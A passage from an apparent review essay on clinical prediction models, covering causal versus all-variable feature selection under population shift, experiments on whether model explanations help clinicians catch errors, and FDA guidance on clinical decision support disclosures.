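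θ_causal = arg min_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here f_θ is a model with weights θ, ℓ is its prediction error, and Q ranges over every population that interventions on the inputs could produce, however extreme. The causal weights have the smallest error in the worst of these populations. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that if there are unstable associations, ordinary fitting will use them and so fail to generalise. But a hospital seldom faces the worst case. If a non-causal marker keeps most of its association with the outcome, a model that uses it can be much more accurate than the causal model.

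### The best inputs in a stable population

When nothing changes, the best inputs are the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. It is the smallest set MB for which

P(Y | MB, V) = P(Y | MB)

for every other variable V. Once a doctor knows the blanket, nothing else in the record says any more about the disease. Effects belong in it because the disease leaves traces in them, and the other causes of those effects help the doctor interpret the traces, as knowing about breakfast helps with a blood glucose reading.

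The term "causal features" can be misleading. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) defines causal feature selection as finding the whole Markov blanket, so a developer who follows that definition can truthfully report using causal features in a model made mostly of markers.

Piccininni and colleagues tested the blanket on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 observations of 25 variables. A computer drew a random causal diagram for each dataset, giving every variable a 10% chance of an arrow from each earlier one, and picked one variable as a yes-no outcome. The researchers then fitted several models and measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, by cross-validation. These are the results for logistic regression in the 62,159 datasets where they could score every method:

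| Inputs | Average number of inputs | Average calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes only | 1.9 | 2.21 |
| Markov blanket | 4.1 | 1.96 |
| All other variables | 24 | 1.98 |

Where the outcome had at least one cause, the causes-only model was better calibrated than the blanket model in only 8% of datasets.

The differences are small, and calibration is a poor measure of what a causes-only model loses. The simulation computed each outcome's log-odds as a weighted sum of its causes, so a logistic regression on those causes has the right form, and its predicted risks should be right on average. With 1,000 observations in each test set, even a perfect model would show some calibration error. That error tends to be smaller for predictions near 0% or 100%, which better-informed models make more often. Comparing AUCs would have shown the loss of information more directly.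 Each test set came from the same population as its training data, so the simulation could not show whether causes-only models keep their accuracy better in other populations.

### One blood marker in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital wants to diagnose kidney disease using diabetes, which can cause it, and blood creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail. Creatinine is high in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it.

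| | High creatinine | Normal creatinine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 160 of 240 have the disease (67%) | 40 of 760 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| No diabetes | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A model without creatinine is easy to interpret causally. If nothing confounds the relationship, diabetes raises the risk of kidney disease by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%. With creatinine in the model, the difference in risk between patients with and without diabetes is 20 points if creatinine is high and 3 if it is normal, and neither figure is the effect of diabetes. The odds ratio for diabetes is 2.25 in both models, because creatinine here depends only on the disease. Creatinine also has by far the larger weight, although lowering it would not treat the disease.

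The readable model is much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.88. Suppose both models are then used at a military hospital where 40% of people with healthy kidneys have high creatinine, because muscle produces creatinine. The squared error below is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and creatinine |
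|---|---|---|
| First hospital: AUC | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| First hospital: squared error | 0.125 | 0.077 |
| Military hospital: AUC | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Military hospital: squared error | 0.125 | 0.159 |

The causes-only model performs exactly as before, as the theory predicts. The model that includes creatinine now badly overstates risk. For patients with diabetes and high creatinine, it predicts a risk of 67% when the true risk is 33%. Yet it still ranks patients better than the causes-only model does. If the military hospital refitted it to enough of its own patients, its squared error would fall to 0.114, below that of the causes-only model. Including creatinine therefore does harm there only if the hospital uses the predicted risks without correcting them.

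### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt compared the two approaches on 16 prediction tasks, eight of them about health. In each task they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. They sorted the inputs using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input. The larger "arguably causal" set also included inputs that might affect the outcome and inputs that both affect it and are affected by it.

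| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Causal inputs | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | Other racial groups | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Hypertension | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | Other routes of admission | Emergency room | 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
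| Long stay in intensive care | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer stays | 5 | 39 | 40 |
| High lead levels in children | Higher incomes | Lower incomes | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| High use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance | 20 | 129 | 218 |

In all 16 tasks, models with every input were the most accurate in both the old groups and the new ones, within the margin of error. In all but one task, they also lost no more accuracy than causes-only models when moved to new groups, and in seven they lost significantly less. The exception was death in hospital, where the causes-only model lost less accuracy because it predicted that practically everyone would survive. In five tasks, including diabetes and hypertension, some inputs were plainly effects of the outcome, and adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new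 groups every time.

Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that look for stable or causal relationships automatically. None beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs. Two of the methods identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, though Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect.

### Whether the tests were fair to causes

The study's most obvious weakness is its short lists of causes. For death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt list only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. They put blood pressure and oxygen levels in the arguably causal set because these also guide treatment. Doctors would not expect the five listed variables to predict who survives intensive care, so the failure of a model restricted to them is weak evidence against causal variables in general.

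Some tasks also broke the theory's assumptions by design. The hypertension models were trained on people of normal weight or less and tested on heavier people, but body weight, which affects blood pressure, was not among the 18 inputs. The theory's guarantee of invariance does not hold when the cause that changes is missing from the inputs. Nastl and Hardt accept this kind of point and do not dispute the theory, but they question whether its assumptions are realistic for data like these.

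Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object to how the inputs were sorted into causal and non-causal. In three of the non-clinical tasks, they found that many inputs in the causal set were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between groups. In predicting income, for example, these included race and place of birth. The relationship between a true, unconfounded cause and the outcome should not change like that, so either the sorting was wrong or there were hidden confounders. For many non-causal inputs, the relationship hardly changed, which would explain why they helped prediction. Machlanski and colleagues add that a cause can be recorded so inaccurately that a well-measured effect predicts better.

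To allow for mistakes in sorting the inputs, Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time and, for most tasks, also tried 500 random subsets of inputs. Almost none of these reduced sets outperformed the full set, and the exceptions all came from a task about schoolwork. One misplaced variable is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although 500 subsets is a tiny sample of the more than 33 million possible with 25 inputs. And if researchers who consult the literature cannot identify stable causes correctly, a hospital's developers will probably struggle too.

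Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, accept Nastl and Hardt's result and explain it by hidden confounding. If an unrecorded common cause of the inputs and the outcome differs between places, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome differs too. Including a marker of the unrecorded cause can then make predictions more stable. Nastl and Hardt's own checks fit this explanation. Removing the hospital's identity from the inputs made sepsis predictions worse in new patients, and removing the state where people lived did the same for hypertension. Neither variable directly causes disease, but both carry information about how patients differ.

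Reddy and colleagues reused the sorting on eight datasets, three of them medical. These are the average accuracies for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method:

| Inputs | Same groups | New groups | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from keeping only near-certain causes. Dropping only the inputs that were probably not causes lowered accuracy in new groups by 0.3 points, and with three of the other four methods it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The evidence for hidden confounding is less direct. Reddy and colleagues infer it because inputs, outcomes and the relationships between them all varied between groups, but the same pattern could appear if causes really do act differently in different groups.

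### When a causal restriction helps

Machlanski and colleagues built a simulation in which the causes-only model wins:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the cause, r is a set of other inputs with weights b, and s is 1 in the training data. The model with all inputs predicted better when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model with only x predicted better when s became −1, which reversed the other correlations.

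A short calculation shows how large the change has to be. Suppose the inputs are independent, the noise and every input have a variance of 1, and there are plenty of training data. If B is the sum of the squared weights in b, the expected squared errors are

causes only: 1 + s²B

all inputs: 1 + (1 − s)²B

The causes-only model predicts better only when s is below one half, meaning that the other associations have lost more than half their strength. At s = −1, where those associations reverse, its error is 1 + B, compared with 1 + 4B for the model that also uses them. However, the equation computes y from r, so r is a cause of y in the simulation despite being labelled non-causal. The simulation therefore shows the danger of relying on associations that reverse, whether or not they are causal.

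Nastl and Hardt's simulations used a diagram with causes, effects and confounders. The causes-only model predicted best only when the change was large and affected nothing but the outcome's effects.

Evidence from real data is mixed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) trained models under a constraint meant to separate causal from unstable information. On real-world datasets, these models had the best worst-group accuracy, but their average accuracy was only competitive. This is consistent with a worst-case guarantee.

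*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a network on the direct causes of outcomes in patients aged 75 or under. The network predicted accurately in older patients, but a version fine-tuned on all the inputs did even better. Causal knowledge may have been a useful starting point, but leaving out the other inputs did not improve prediction.

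Nastl and Hardt mention another clinical case that might favour causal modelling. Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002, and performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The drop was much smaller when experts had first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity. But a grouped creatinine reading is still a marker rather than a cause, so the case mainly supports measuring things consistently, not selecting causal variables.

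A less drastic option is the "stable blanket", which drops only the effects of the disease whose behaviour changes, along with anything that depends on them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with skin cancer. One symptom looks different across skin tones, so a model for a new population should leave it out. Another symptom may look the same, and dropping it would waste information. In the kidney example, the stable blanket would exclude creatinine at the military hospital and keep it at an ordinary one.

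A developer often can't know beforehand which symptoms will change. Kostin and colleagues therefore fit several candidate models to the old data, then use a few patients with known outcomes from the new population to choose or combine them. They prove for linear regression that the number of new patients needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates. With too few patients, no method can reliably match the better candidate. Large changes produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very unlike the old one.

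### What would settle the matter

Defenders of causal variables need a clinical dataset on which their models predict better. Experts would have to agree on the causes before seeing any results, and the list would have to include the main physiological ones rather than just age and sex. In new hospitals, the causes-only model should then have lower error than both a model with all the inputs and one that drops only the markers expected to change. If refitting the full model to a few hundred local patients gave the same benefit, the restriction would have little practical value. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on the defenders of causal variables, which is reasonable after 16 tasks without a clear success.

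Defenders of all-variable models have to show that the models keep their advantage after the changes most likely to make a marker unreliable, such as a new laboratory method, a new rule about whom to test, or a treatment that alters the marker without curing the disease. Most of Nastl and Hardt's health tasks instead compared groups of patients who differed by race, weight, income or insurance. Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare outcomes, because a model can score well by predicting that nobody will die. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, but neither measure would reveal the problem at the military hospital, where patients were told that a 33% risk was 67%. A convincing test would report calibration separately for each new hospital.

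## What clinicians want from explanations and what they do with them

Suppose the software at the military hospital showed doctors that its predictions of kidney disease depend mostly on creatinine. A doctor might then realise that the predicted risk for a muscular soldier was too high. Many arguments for explanations assume that clinicians want this kind of information and would use it this way. Researchers have interviewed clinicians about what they want and run experiments to test whether explanations change their decisions.

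### What clinicians ask for

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports early interviews with six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not expected. The emergency clinicians imagined a program that ranked a patient who seemed well as high risk.

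The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which of the patient's measurements led to the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted those measurements to fit current medical evidence. They asked how certain the model was, and regarded the answer as a kind of explanation. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it was less accurate. All ten said they would keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

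*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about what to do with a prediction and how it fitted into their work. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more. Clinicians learned a system's strengths and limits partly by trying it out. They mostly left it to institutions to decide whether a system could be trusted, but said they had little support when its output was uncertain or wrong.

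Both samples are small, and the Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning and were responding to hypothetical tools. Surveys also find strong support for explanations in general. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of 33 physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before seeing any, and that their ratings hardly changed afterwards.

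Clinicians also worry about errors they might not notice. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees feared that AI would give wrong answers with great confidence. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance in an uncertain voice, but that a junior doctor may not feel able to question a machine whose answers sound confident.

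### Causes, familiar risk factors or grounds for a decision

Doctors who ask for an explanation may want different things, which call for different kinds of model. The patient in the earlier example has a 30% risk of kidney disease, has hypertension and takes insulin. A doctor who wants to know what to change needs a prediction under intervention, such as the patient's risk with and without a blood pressure drug. A doctor who wants to check that the model relies on familiar risk factors could use a points score, or a feature attribution that has passed the tests described above. A doctor who has to defend a decision to a colleague needs evidence that the model has been accurate for similar patients, and findings in this patient that support the decision.

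Clinicians in the Toronto interviews expressed all three wishes. Some wanted to see similar past patients to learn what doctors had done for them and how it had turned out. That is a causal question, which a list of similar patients answers poorly because of confounding. Clinicians also wanted inputs that fit medical evidence, meaning familiar risk factors. The most common theme was justification, and familiar risk factors help with that too, since a colleague will readily accept them.

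This somewhat supports transparent models, and post hoc explanations if they are accurate. It gives little support to the claim that every input must be a cause, because a doctor can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a marker such as creatinine. It also carries a risk, because an explanation made only of familiar risk factors is easy to defend even if it misdescribes the model or the prediction is wrong.

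### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Experiments on explanations variously measure how much clinicians say they trust the model, how often they agree with it, and how accurate their diagnoses are. A few test whether clinicians reject wrong predictions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and gets 80 right. One doctor always accepts the model's answer. Another overrides 12 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but also 8 of the 80 correct ones.

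| | Always accepts | Sometimes overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 80% |
| Correct diagnoses | 80% | 84% |
| Model's errors caught | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If an explanation persuaded the more sceptical doctor to accept every answer, agreement would rise by 20 percentage points but accuracy would fall by 4 points, so a researcher who measured only agreement would report a success.

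*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines appropriate reliance as following the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own, and ignoring the model when its estimate is worse.

### Trust and agreement

Nobody knows the best doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for a given patient with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe both for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, a doctor saw only the medical record. For others, the doctor also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the inputs that most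 influenced that dose.

Compared with doctors who saw only the record, those who saw the AI's dose changed the fluid rate by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml when the explanation was added. The average change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Seeing colleagues' prescriptions had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The AI's suggestion therefore influenced doctors, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. Because there is no agreed correct dose, the experiment could not show whether the AI improved the prescriptions.

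Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that clinicians' own reports are a doubtful way to judge explanations. They also say the explanations may have had so little effect because the suggestion alone had persuaded everyone who was going to be persuaded, because a bare list of inputs was too simple, or because doctors facing one case after another had settled into a habit of using or ignoring the list.

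Studies disagree about whether explanations increase clinicians' trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports increases in both. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), clinicians in that experiment diagnosed 15 skin lesions without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that named the suspicious features and marked them on the image. Everyone went through these stages in the same order with the same lesions, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the lesions a third time.

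Nicolson and colleagues also added an explanation in the last of three stages, and trust did not rise. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training data. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates. By the end, they were significantly less willing to use such software in their own practice than at the start. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match their own way of judging the images.

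### Diagnostic accuracy

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with it to the same prediction shown alone. Jabbour and colleagues did this in an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. They deliberately biased the model for three of the six patients.

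*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. These are the results of both experiments, together with those of Nicolson and colleagues:

| | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model: accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
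| Respiratory failure, biased model: accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans: accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of fetus: average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In every row, the prediction changed the clinicians' performance more than the explanation did. Performance was always better with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant for the brain scans, the fetal ages or the biased model. For the standard model, the confidence intervals with and without explanations overlap heavily. The neurosurgeons and sonographers saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of their improvement.

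The consistent direction of the results suggests that image explanations may help a little on average, but their effect varies widely between people. Some of Nicolson and colleagues' participants made larger errors with explanations than without them. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were shown, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, contrary to what one would expect from the sepsis experiment, but a correlation among ten people is weak evidence.

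These participants would have done best by copying the model's estimates, which had an average error of 9.4 days. The task was also unusual for them, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. In their everyday work, they would have more knowledge of their own with which to judge a model's estimates.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found a clearer benefit. They gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis and analysed six cases. Some suggestions came with an annotation marking where the problem was. They attributed the advice either to an AI or to a radiologist. Annotations raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4% among radiologists, but only the first result was statistically significant.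 This is weak evidence that specialists benefit less, since the two estimates are close and chance could explain the gap.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made it more persuasive also made the diagnoses more accurate. The annotations showed where a disease was visible, which is useful but differs from showing what a model relied on. On the hardest case, the annotations seem to have helped even the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues also found that radiologists were more confident in a diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate.

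Other experiments show clinicians the predictions and explanations only together, so any change in performance could come from the predictions alone. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten patients with lung cancer, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. They correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%, but became slightly worse at identifying those whose disease was not.

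The models in the lung cancer study were ordinary regressions, but the physicians saw SHAP explanations of them. None of these experiments had clinicians read a whole points score or a set of additive curves, so they are better evidence about post hoc explanations than about transparent models. They did not test Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's suggestion that a less accurate model might help more patients if doctors understood it.

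### Catching the model's errors

The biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the situation at the military hospital. Its predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they did not eliminate it.

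According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information that the model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This clue did not help clinicians, possibly because ribs lie across the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coloured patch could refer to either. Clinicians also had to decide that the highlighted area was a reason to reject the prediction, not a place where they had missed something.

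Earlier studies were also discouraging. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, and another in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations for psychiatric drugs. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, even though most of them had said explanations were important.

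Explanations written by a language model could be more persuasive than a heat map. Orson Xu of Columbia University led an experiment on this, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation.

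DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read a language model's explanation. When the AI was right, the written explanation improved their accuracy more than the other formats did. The explanation made them follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell which it was.

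The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But the explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. A comparison of accuracy would not show this benefit, but it could matter in practice, because a doctor who is rightly unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the persuasive effect weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

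Intensive care doctors were much better at catching errors in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses for each, and then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones from being carried out automatically. In 92% of the dangerous cases, they either said they would stop the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion.

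The errors in this experiment were easier to catch because the dangerous doses were extreme, the doctors were working in their own specialty, and they had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. The *Nature Medicine* experiment suggests that this order matters. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view.

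Doctors in the simulation also stopped safe recommendations often enough that it would be a problem in practice. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is dangerous and doctors behave the same way. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 decisions might be reasonable, since good doctors disagree about doses in sepsis, but a hospital would lose much of the benefit of an accurate system.

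Every doctor in the simulation saw four kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for indirect evidence in the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. If doctors used the explanations to find out what was wrong, they should have looked at them more when the dose was dangerous. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the difference came from the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation about 94 times when the dose was dangerous and 75 times when it was safe.

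That increase of a quarter was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size, so the data do not show that doctors ignored the explanations. A simpler account is that an intensive care doctor can recognise an extreme dose without one. The doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but those who rated a type of explanation more highly did not look at it more.

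Explanations would be most valuable for errors that are hard to recognise from the prediction alone, such as a predicted risk of 67% that should be 33%. The biased predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study are a better test of this than extreme doses, and explanations made little difference in that study.

### Explanations in published models

Most researchers who publish an explanation with a clinical model do not test the explanation on clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in adults with sepsis.

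| What the study reported | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the model | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| A test on outside data | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

SHAP was the most common method. Most of the explanations ranked inputs by their importance across all patients, so a doctor cannot use them to see why one patient's predicted risk is high. Mazza and colleagues found few studies that connected an explanation to a treatment decision or to anything clinicians did. The gap between 64 and 38 is also notable, because developers can check calibration with data they already have, and doctors cannot use a predicted risk sensibly unless it is roughly right.

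*Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies containing 98 models. Forty were opaque models to which developers had added a post hoc explanation, most often SHAP. The reviewers concluded that the results were hard to interpret or act on because inputs were poorly defined, the choice of explanation was not justified and clinical relevance was limited.

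### Whether clinicians read attributions as causes

Both reviews contain explanations that a clinician could easily misread. In the sepsis models, vasopressor treatment was one of the inputs that explanations highlighted most often. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, so the treatment predicts death even if it saves lives. In models that diagnose surgical infections, care given after the operation was often among the most important inputs. A doctor who suspects an infection will order tests and treatment, and a model can learn to detect the infection from those orders.

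An experienced intensive care doctor would not stop vasopressors because of a SHAP plot, but the danger of mistaking a highlighted input for a cause is greater when the input's effects are less well known. Evidence about how clinicians interpret explanations in those cases is thin and indirect. None of the experiments described above asked clinicians whether they took a highlighted input to be a cause, or tested whether they would change a treatment because of it.

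Some doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment complained that the inputs listed as important were not physiologically plausible. They seem to have expected the list to reflect how the body works, though they may have expected only familiar markers. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma for developers. One reason to use AI is that it can find patterns doctors have not noticed, but such patterns will not persuade doctors who judge an explanation by its plausibility.

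In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians compared SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which state how a patient's inputs would have to differ for the model to give another prediction. Many liked SHAP for a quick overview and wanted counterfactual explanations for difficult cases. One said that counterfactual explanations support dynamic "what-if" reasoning, which could mean asking what the model would have predicted from a lower blood pressure, or what would happen if the clinician lowered the patient's blood pressure. A counterfactual explanation shows only the first, for the same reason that entering a lower weight into QRISK does not show the benefit of losing weight.

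Experts writing for clinicians sometimes encourage them to read explanations as causal. Abgrall and colleagues describe early-warning models that identify the factors behind each patient's prediction, and write that doctors can respond better by "focusing on modifiable factors". Insulin is a modifiable factor in the kidney model, but that is not a reason to stop giving it. Clinicians may also need help understanding the numbers. The developers of a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS concluded in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken or written explanation.

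A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give doctors the record of a patient whose treatment is associated with a bad outcome only because sicker patients receive it. One group of doctors would see only the predicted risk. A second group would also see that the treatment contributed most to that prediction. A third would see the same information as the second, plus a sentence explaining that the contribution does not measure the treatment's effect. The researchers would then ask all the doctors whether they would continue the treatment.

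The choice of treatment matters because doctors know too much about insulin or vasopressors to be misled. An alternative is to vary the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the contributions among the inputs and showing the result to clinicians without telling them it was faulty. If doctors changed their treatment plans according to which input got the largest number, they would be treating attributions as advice about what to change. Such an experiment would need about 140 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share who would stop the treatment, which is fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited for each of their groups.

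## What regulators and reporting standards ask of explanations

Regulators and journal editors influence which explanations doctors see, because developers have to satisfy them before selling or publishing a model. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 30% may ask how the model calculated it, what happened to similar patients, or how a different treatment would change the risk. Most rules require developers to give some information about past patients. They are vaguer about the calculation and barely cover the effect of treatment.

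### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in December 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not binding, but developers follow it closely because it shows which products the FDA will leave alone. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

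- **Inputs.** It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a genetic sequence.
- **Medical information.** It works with the sort of information that doctors exchange about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations.** It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
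- **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. Most of the models in hospital records could use the exemption, but a neural network that reads X-rays cannot, however well its developer explains it.

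To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure. The developer of the model that diagnoses kidney disease from diabetes and creatinine might write:

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Helps doctors diagnose kidney disease in adults. Not for urgent decisions |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Diabetes status from the record, and creatinine from a blood test |
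| How the developer built and tested the model, in plain language | Logistic regression, fitted to 2,000 patients at one general hospital. AUC 0.88 there. Not tested elsewhere |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | Creatinine is high. The record does not show muscle mass |

This label would have helped the doctor at the military hospital, where the model's risk estimates were too high. Without any weights or SHAP values, the doctor could see from the label that the data came from a different kind of hospital, and would know that muscle raises creatinine.

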